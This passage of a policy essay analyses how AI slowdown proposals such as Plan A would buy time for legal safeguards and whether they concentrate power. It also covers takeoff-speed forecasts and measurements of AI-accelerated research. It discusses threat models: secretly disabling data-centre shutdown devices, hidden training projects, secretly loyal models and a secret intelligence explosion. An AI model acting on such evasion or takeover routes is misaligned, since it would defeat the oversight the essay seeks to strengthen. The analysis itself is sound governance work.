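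In the Tarn example, the journalist's report came 40% of the way through takeoff, and enforcement became impossible at 80%. A government that started on the first day would have 80% of takeoff available, and one that waited for the report would have 40%. If a slowdown stretches every part of a one-year takeoff equally, the different processes need these multiples:

| Process | Time needed | If officials start on the first day | If they wait for the report |
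|---|---|---|---|
| A law as fast as California's SB 53 | 1 year | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Tarn's government | 2 years | 2.5 | 5 |
| A five-year legal process | 5 years | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| A case like the one over Google search | 7 years | 8.75 | 17.5 |

Slowing takeoff by the larger multiples would require very deep cuts in computing power. Larsen says his group's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research computing power would make takeoff six times slower, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. Kokotajlo's rougher estimate is three times slower. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, making takeoff 12.5 times slower would require a cut of about 26-fold on Larsen's figure and about 200-fold on Kokotajlo's.

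By comparison, the 70% and 25% rule would leave companies with the equivalent of 10% of their computing power for capability research. That would be at most a tenfold cut, even if they would otherwise have spent all their computing power on such research. Takeoff would last three to six years, which is long enough for a law that takes one year but too short for the five-year process.

Amodei's waiting period could add more time than it first appears to, because it would recur with each new generation of models. If takeoff took 20 generations, the 19 waits between them would total about three to five years. This is an upper limit, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait, and companies could release fewer generations with bigger improvements.

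The next table applies the proposals to a takeoff that would otherwise last a year. It assumes a three-month delay for Plan C and measures Plan A from the 2029 deal to 2040.

| Proposal | Length of takeoff | Time between the report and the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Plan C | About 15 months | 6 months |
| American limits alone | Up to about 2 years | Up to 10 months |
| Amodei's waiting period, if every country adopted it | At most 4 to 6 years | At most 20 to 27 months |
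| Plan A | About 11 years | 4.4 years |
| Plan S | Depends on how development resumes | Unknown |

Even under Plan A, a five-year process that began only with the journalist's report would finish about seven months after the deadline. But companies would have to publish their research, so officials could start much earlier. A case opened on the first day would have almost nine years, which is enough even for one as slow as the Google search case.

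In the scenario, though, the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Judges would have to decide cases about companies and markets that were changing faster than any in history, so courts may take longer to respond than in the 2020s.

The ten months gained from American limits alone would be too short for antitrust action, but long enough for a court order, an emergency law or powers that take effect at a threshold. A year gained before takeoff could be more useful than a year gained during it, because Congress could put auditors and access controls in place while the companies still depended on human staff.

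## Whether a slowdown would spread power or concentrate it

The extra time from a slowdown helps courts and legislatures only if the slowdown's rules don't put someone else beyond their control. The AI Futures Project expects Plan A, its proposed deal between the United States and China, to spread power among dozens of companies in several countries. Critics reply that a slowdown needs an enforcer, who would also gain power.

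### How going slower could spread power

A slowdown that keeps everyone at today's pace would make a lead much less valuable, even if nobody caught up. A three-month lead would mean a capability advantage of about 1.8 times, compared with 316 times if progress were ten times faster.

Followers could also catch up while the leader waits. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compares AI in the scenario's mid-2030s to packaged food, with many equivalent products on sale and labels that list the ingredients.

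Competition between companies in one country would not be enough to keep power spread out. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that several leading companies under one government are "a monopoly waiting to happen", because the government could nationalise them all and leave one man in control.

A slowdown would give institutions more time to adapt. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a critic at Google DeepMind, argues that companies could gather more evidence and governments could respond more sensibly to sweeping changes.

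Finally, publishing the research would make misuse easier to see. Kokotajlo asks how the Supreme Court could judge whether a president was using AI unconstitutionally if the justices did not know how developers had trained it or what it was doing. Publication would also expose a biased regulator, since anyone could check whether a company it punished had behaved differently from one it spared. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* ranks making abuses of power harder second among its reasons for publishing everything, after better decisions by governments and companies.

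Cotra supports this argument with her experience at METR. In Planned Obsolescence, she describes having to justify in advance every piece of information that METR wanted to publish about AI companies. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

Each step depends on a condition that a slowdown might not meet.

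| Step | What must be true |
|---|---|
| A lead buys less | The slowdown binds the leader, including its secret projects |
| Followers catch up | They can keep advancing while the leader waits, and can get chips and research |
| Institutions adapt | They use the extra time before the leader can weaken them |
| Misuse becomes visible | Someone independent can understand the evidence and act on it |

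The first condition matters most, because a slowdown that the leader secretly ignores is worse than no slowdown. Suppose Tarn is three months ahead of a rival, and both promise to stay at today's tenfold yearly growth. If Tarn secretly goes ten times faster while its rival keeps the promise, the gap reaches a factor of 316 after three months and about 56,000 after six. If both had raced openly at the faster pace, the gap would have stayed at 316.

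That example assumes Tarn has enough chips to move at full speed in secret. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's view that a hidden project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. But Tarn might cheat inside a known data centre, or a government might exempt its own military project. A president with an exempt project would benefit from everyone else's restraint just as Tarn would.

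Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* doubts the last condition. In the plan's own examples of failure, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to companies or a leader decides to race ahead and dares others to stop him. The threat of punishment can deter cheating but can't stop officials from explaining away ambiguous evidence. Algorism's remedy is a code of conduct that asks leaders to be truthful and repair the harm they cause, which would do little to stop someone who wanted to seize power. Publishing the evidence is a better remedy because outsiders could challenge the official interpretation, though they would still need a court or legislature able to act.

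### Government control over computing power

A government with the power to stop dangerous training runs could also use it to stop a political opponent's harmless one. This is a serious objection to a slowdown if, as nonplus estimated, heads of government account for most of the risk of extreme power concentration. Governments could also use inspections to spy. If businesses and political parties rely on AI for advice, a government with access to the data centres might read the opposition's plans. Plan A promises to keep customers' conversations private, but governments could later drop that promise and keep the access.

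*The Intelligence Curse* makes a broader case against central control. Its title refers to the danger that states and companies will stop investing in people once AI does their work. It argues that locking down AI is the most likely way to cause this, and that pausing or centralising AI would also concentrate power.

One example in *The Intelligence Curse* is a proposal from the campaign group PauseAI for a global body that could decide when anyone may train a model with more than a billion parameters, a threshold below the size of GPT-2. PauseAI concedes that centralisation might make takeovers more likely. *The Intelligence Curse* compares such plans to the Leninist promise of a temporary dictatorship that would wither away. In practice, that dictatorship gave Stalin a stronger state with no reason to give up power.

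One proposal is to remove the reasons for emergency control rather than impose it. Governments would fund crash programmes to defend against engineered pandemics, hacking and rogue AI. Developers would build tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and many people would own and use AI.

These defences would be useful at any takeoff speed, but building them takes time. *The Intelligence Curse* argues for keeping people economically necessary for as long as possible, partly because political change is slow. It estimated that people would remain necessary for at least a few years, citing a METR trend that put AI almost seven years away from reliably doing month-long tasks. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every three months, as Chan and colleagues estimate, AI will reach that point much sooner. A slowdown could provide some of the time needed to build the defences.

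How much power a slowdown gives governments also depends on who can shut down whose computing. In Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, distinguishes two kinds of pause button. One lets any of two to five actors shut down computing for everyone, including themselves. The other lets a few actors cut off people they dislike while exempting themselves. Buterin considers Plan A a big improvement because it uses the first kind, giving each side the ability to destroy the other's new data centres.

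That answers only part of the objection, because each government would still regulate its own companies, and a president could favour an ally at home without using the international button. Another critic, Ramez Naam, accepts that the plan has anti-authoritarian aims but calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". Mowshowitz replies that democracies have imposed heavy restrictions, such as Covid lockdowns and drug laws, without becoming dictatorships. But those restrictions did not give officials control over machines that could do most work. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of the plan's defenders concedes that the plan would increase government involvement in AI.

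The risk of concentrating power would be greatest if governments slowed AI by merging the leading companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralising development would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power. Limits that apply equally to separate companies carry less of this risk, especially if a statute sets them in advance.

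Rejecting a slowdown would not keep governments out either. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 without any slowdown law.

### Protection for the leading companies

Companies that agree to slow down could also agree to protect their dominance, especially if they had an antitrust exemption. Even a law that treats every company equally can preserve the leader's advantage.

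Suppose Tarn's AI is three times as capable as its rival's, and a law lets every company improve its AI threefold each year. After a year, the rival reaches Tarn's present level, but Tarn is still three times ahead. If the law instead sets a ceiling at Tarn's present level, the rival catches up after a year. A regulator using the SAFE AI Act's power over the pace of growth could therefore accidentally preserve the existing ranking. Plan A has a ceiling that governments raise together, which gives companies that are behind a chance to catch up.

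Kokotajlo calls a monopoly or oligopoly on AI "terrible", and Plan A's main protection against one is to publish the leading companies' methods. Boaz Barak of OpenAI praised this part of the plan. But Cotra warns that publication would mean forcing the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property. She expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors.

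Auditors who had to keep the companies' methods confidential could still find secret loyalties, but they would do little to help newcomers. The objection is therefore stronger against the kind of slowdown that companies are most likely to accept. Legislators could reduce the problem by setting a ceiling and requiring companies to license older methods to competitors.

### A faster takeoff after a collapse

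The danger of a failed deal grows as companies add chips. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson estimates that the world would have 100 times as much computing power by 2033 as when the slowdown began, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. He assumes that every tenfold increase makes takeoff five times faster, while Kokotajlo's rougher estimate is about three times. The table shows how long a takeoff might then last if it would originally have taken a year.

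| When the deal fails | Davidson's assumption | Kokotajlo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | About two weeks | About five weeks |
| 2040 | Less than a day | About four days |

A reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that research can't speed up this much, because some steps take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment takes a week, extra chips won't shorten it. The shortest figures are therefore implausible, but even a five-week takeoff would be too fast for almost every slow safeguard to work.

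Algorithms would accumulate during the slowdown, as well as chips. Under the deal, companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and governments would ban the dangerous ones. A company that broke the deal could immediately use every banned algorithm. More companies and countries would also be able to break the deal, so spreading power could make the slowdown less stable. If a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented a software intelligence explosion, the slowdown might even make one possible.

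Davidson sees three problems with relying on each side to destroy the other's new data centres:

- **Detection.** A few days' delay might let the cheat finish its intelligence explosion or copy its best models elsewhere.
- **Destruction.** The cheat could secretly disable the shutdown devices and send troops to defend its data centres.
- **Willingness.** A government that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own.

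Davidson worries most about whether governments would be willing to carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works by discouraging each side from attacking, but here governments would have to attack if someone cheated, and fear of retaliation would discourage them. They would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent rapid rebuilding, and by then these might make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests that AI systems could launch the attack automatically, which would remove the delay, but anyone who gained control of those systems could cripple a country.

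Disagreements could also end the deal before anyone cheated. Plan A has no voting rule or court for deciding which research to ban, so its critics fear that governments would settle disputes with threats. Kokotajlo replies that he would welcome a better procedure, but that openness and the ability to destroy data centres would be an improvement even without one. Mowshowitz says that Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan before publication, argues in *Selective Optimism* that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are realistic predictions. This matters here because the story partly assumes that governments will decide wisely.

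Davidson leans towards a different design that would freeze the chip supply and allow slow improvements in software. If those improvements proved too risky, governments could add chips later, but they would find it very hard to destroy chips they already had. One drawback is that software advances leak more easily to hidden projects. Another is that AI improved mainly through extra computing power may be safer, because people can more easily read its reasoning.

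### Time for autocracies to catch up

Under Plan A, American AI companies would lose much of their lead over Chinese ones. Forethought gives these shares of the world's computing power:

| | Before the deal | Plan A in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| Other countries | 12% | 45% |

China's computing power would rise from a tenth of America's to more than half. If the deal then failed and neither side destroyed the new data centres, China would be much better placed to win the race. Even if both sides destroyed them, China would keep the published algorithms and probably its advances in chipmaking. Davidson fears that a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator.

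Power also spreads in the same figures, since countries other than the two superpowers gain the most. Without a slowdown, the United States might keep its lead but stop being a democracy. Kokotajlo points out that a president can't use nuclear weapons to win domestic political struggles, whereas superintelligence would be extremely effective for that purpose. He also expects an American slowdown to slow Chinese companies, because they learn from American ones.

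Davidson considers the objection far from decisive, because Plan A would reduce the risk of AI itself taking over much more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance. That is a good reason to support the plan overall, but not for someone worried only about people seizing power. Openness would also restrain Chinese leaders less than American ones. Foreign researchers might discover that a Chinese model was secretly loyal to China's leader, but China has no independent court that could order its removal.

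A deal that kept China permanently behind might avoid this problem, but China would have little reason to sign it. One commentator quoted by Mowshowitz thinks China might accept equality with the United States but would refuse a deal that locked in American superiority.

### What better design can fix

Governments can avoid protecting the leading companies by setting ceilings and publishing research, and they can limit the danger of a collapse by freezing the supply of chips. The other two objections apply more widely, because any compulsory slowdown needs an enforcer and any slowdown that lets followers catch up can help autocracies among them. The ratings below are rough judgements.

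| Type of slowdown | Abuse by a head of government | Protection for leading companies | Danger if it collapses | Help for autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among American companies | Low | High if research stays secret | High if they keep adding chips | High, because it binds nobody abroad |
| American limits on growth | High if officials can make exceptions | High, because the ranking may freeze | High if companies keep adding chips | Moderate, because Chinese progress may slow too |
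| Plan A | Moderate, because each government still regulates its own companies | Low if companies publish their research | High unless governments destroy the new data centres | High, because China catches up |
| International freeze on new chips | Moderate, because governments control supply | High for companies that already own chips | Lower | Lower, because America keeps its hardware lead |

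## How fast takeoff is likely to be, and how one could tell

The risks of a slowdown are easier to accept if takeoff would otherwise last only months. Forecasters disagree about how likely such a fast takeoff is, and a few AI companies hold much of the evidence that could settle the question.

### Forecasts of a fast takeoff

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates what might happen once AI can do all AI research. It varies three unknowns: the initial speed-up in software progress (2 to 32 times), how far software can improve before it reaches physical limits, and r, the ratio that must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. The range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2, which allows for progress fizzling out but leans towards an explosion.

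They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. A year of progress means as much as AI has recently made in a year, including the gains from extra chips, although in the simulation all the progress comes from better software. For scale, OpenAI's best model three years ago was a version of GPT-4.

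In one model, the chance of a fast takeoff once AI research is fully automated depends on how much more progress it would take to turn a human-level AI researcher into superintelligence. The chance is roughly 60% if it would take three years' worth of progress and roughly 20% if it would take ten. Growth in the supply of chips would raise both figures. The researchers who built the model call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

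The AI Futures Project forecasts takeoff speed, and its *AI Futures Model* (2025) also predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become superintelligent. In the fast projection described earlier, AI's boost to software research grows from modest to enormous in under a year.

The results depend heavily on a few assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures model has 33 parameters. One of them controls whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, and changing it can move the predicted date for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and predicts that more than 99% of AI research will be automated in late 2032.

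The group's forecasts have also moved in both directions. The December 2025 model's forecast for full coding automation was three to five years later than its predecessor's. But in a November 2026 debate (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Kokotajlo said the odds were slightly better than even that AI would automate the whole AI research process in 2027. Forecasts that shift this much are a poor reason to rely on any one takeoff speed.

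Paul Christiano once expected AI to speed up research gradually enough to give warning, but he now sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

### The sceptics

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, took the other side in the November debate. Erdil puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil argues that nobody has enough evidence that AI working with a fixed pool of chips and data could keep improving itself by many factors of ten before progress stalled.

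The two agreed that this difference is not huge and that society needs a plan either way. Even Erdil's figure, a chance of up to one in five, is high when choosing safeguards. A government that relied only on antitrust and new laws would be betting that the event would not happen.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader sceptical case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them are separate steps. Factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electric power because owners had to redesign them around it. In risky fields such as medicine, organisations adopt AI slowly because mistakes can do serious harm, and AI can learn much of what it needs only by being used there.

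Recent tests give some support for distinguishing capable models from useful ones. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard the group expects of employees, although the first two top its index of AI capabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the dispute in a November 2025 joint statement with Kokotajlo and others. They accepted that AI able to do everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Both sides also said that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

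### Three points that divide them

The dispute over computing power is about whether a large AI workforce could make progress without many more experiments. The published statistical estimates described earlier conflict, and experience inside the companies is also ambiguous. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since tracking began, but OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) notes that its computing power had also grown a lot. OpenAI expects chips to become a more important limit as other obstacles disappear. A clear test would be a company whose progress kept accelerating while its computing power stayed flat, but no leading company is in that position.

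The value of r depends on how hard new ideas become to find. Takeoff speed also depends on what sort of ideas AI can have. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, separates research with a measurable goal from research in which somebody has to work out what the goal should be. In a discussion summarised by 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), he argues that progress could stall if it needs a new basic method and AI cannot invent one. OpenAI's staff credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said the company's coding agent helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about two months later.

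The remaining disagreement is about how quickly AI progress will change the physical world. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe feedback loops in software, chip design and chip production. If the software loop peters out, a takeoff that depends on the other two has to wait for new chips and factories, which outsiders can see. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that people still have to adopt the results.

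### What OpenAI's 46% shows

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (18 November 2026) estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

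The agents have clearly become more useful to researchers, but part of the rise may come from people learning what to delegate. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the period. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the 46% is not a share of all research.

Even an accurate figure for the share of work AI does would not translate directly into speed. If AI did 46% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would take 54% as long, so research would go about 1.9 times as fast. With 90% automated, it would go ten times as fast, and with 99%, a hundred times. The tasks that AI does badly therefore matter more as the automated share grows. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code to run models for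 users. According to OpenAI's September report, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents did.

Researchers also disagree about how much faster people must work for AI to improve twice as fast. Anthropic estimated that this would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of that estimate. It puts the necessary speed-up at about five times and reads the AI Futures model as implying about eight. On Redwood's view, a company whose staff actually worked four times faster would already be close to doubling the pace of AI progress. But staff surveys are weak evidence of such a gain because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up, as METR argued in May in its review of an earlier Anthropic report.

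### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

For a more direct measurement, staff from METR, an outside organization, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

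Scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities have grown 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) cautions that other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

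If the pace stayed at double the old rate, Tarn's ten-year takeoff would take five years, which is still not fast. The government's four-year window would shrink to two years, exactly as long as it needs to respond. The greater danger is that the pace keeps doubling. If it doubled every six months from now on, the next 12 months would bring about four years of progress at the old rate, and the 12 months after that would bring about 17.

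Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation of this kind leads to superintelligence within a year. One measured doubling cannot show that more will follow. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Avoiding helping competitors is a legitimate reason to redact it, but the redactions leave governments relying on METR's judgement of data they have not seen.

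### Four signs to watch

Certain signs would justify moving effort from slow safeguards, such as antitrust cases, to access controls and other measures that must be ready beforehand. The warning times below are rough judgements and assume a fast takeoff is coming.

| Sign | Who can see it today | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more of the research and progress accelerates | Company staff and invited evaluators | Up to a year, minus any delay in publishing |
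| New generations of models arrive sooner | Anyone for released models, but only insiders for internal ones | Weeks to a few months |
| Internal models pull ahead of public ones | Company staff and invited evaluators | Months if the company reports it, otherwise none |
| The first developer pulls ahead of the third | Anyone, but only for released models | Little |

**Research automation** gives the earliest warning because it helps cause a fast takeoff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, explains that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence must come from inside the companies. Anthropic has since proposed publishing measures of how much research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*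 also promises to embed evaluators from several organisations. In the METR assessment, though, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and capabilities.

Much of the warning time can pass before a finding is published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's models of 15 July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. It was published on 5 November, 113 days later, which is about three-quarters of the window in Tarn's one-year takeoff. In August, the public version of an Anthropic document said that AI was not yet speeding up the company's research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the figure just below two and called a higher one plausible. Officials should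 therefore ask companies for the estimate and its range, as well as whether they have crossed a threshold.

Faster progress can have other causes. The best scores on Epoch AI's index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links this to reasoning models and new training methods. The jump that came with Claude Mythos Preview may have been a one-off result of building a larger model, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*. Two or three consecutive measurements are better evidence than one, but they take longer to collect.

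**The interval between generations** is easy to track, but it shortens noticeably only late in a takeoff. Suppose a company releases a model after 12 weeks, the next after six and the next after three. An observer would need 21 weeks to see both halvings, and if the pattern continued, all later generations would arrive within the next three weeks. Version numbers can also mislead, because a company may give a small update a new name or keep an important model to itself.

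**The gap between internal and public models** is outsiders' most direct sign of whether a few people have AI that nobody else can match. Companies sometimes reveal a gap by accident or to show off their work, as OpenAI did in October when it published mathematical results from an unreleased model. A regular measure would be better. In November OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before its later training. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with its own curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes such sharing but warns that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a company could make large gains there without any change in its curve.

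**The capability gap between the first and third developers** shows whether anyone could still check the leader. The third developer matters because the second might merge with the leader or join its plans. Anyone can compare released models on a public index, but if the leader keeps its best model private, the public gap will look narrow while the real one grows. A widening public gap is therefore a reason to speed up safeguards, but a narrow one is reassuring only if an auditor has seen the models each company uses internally.
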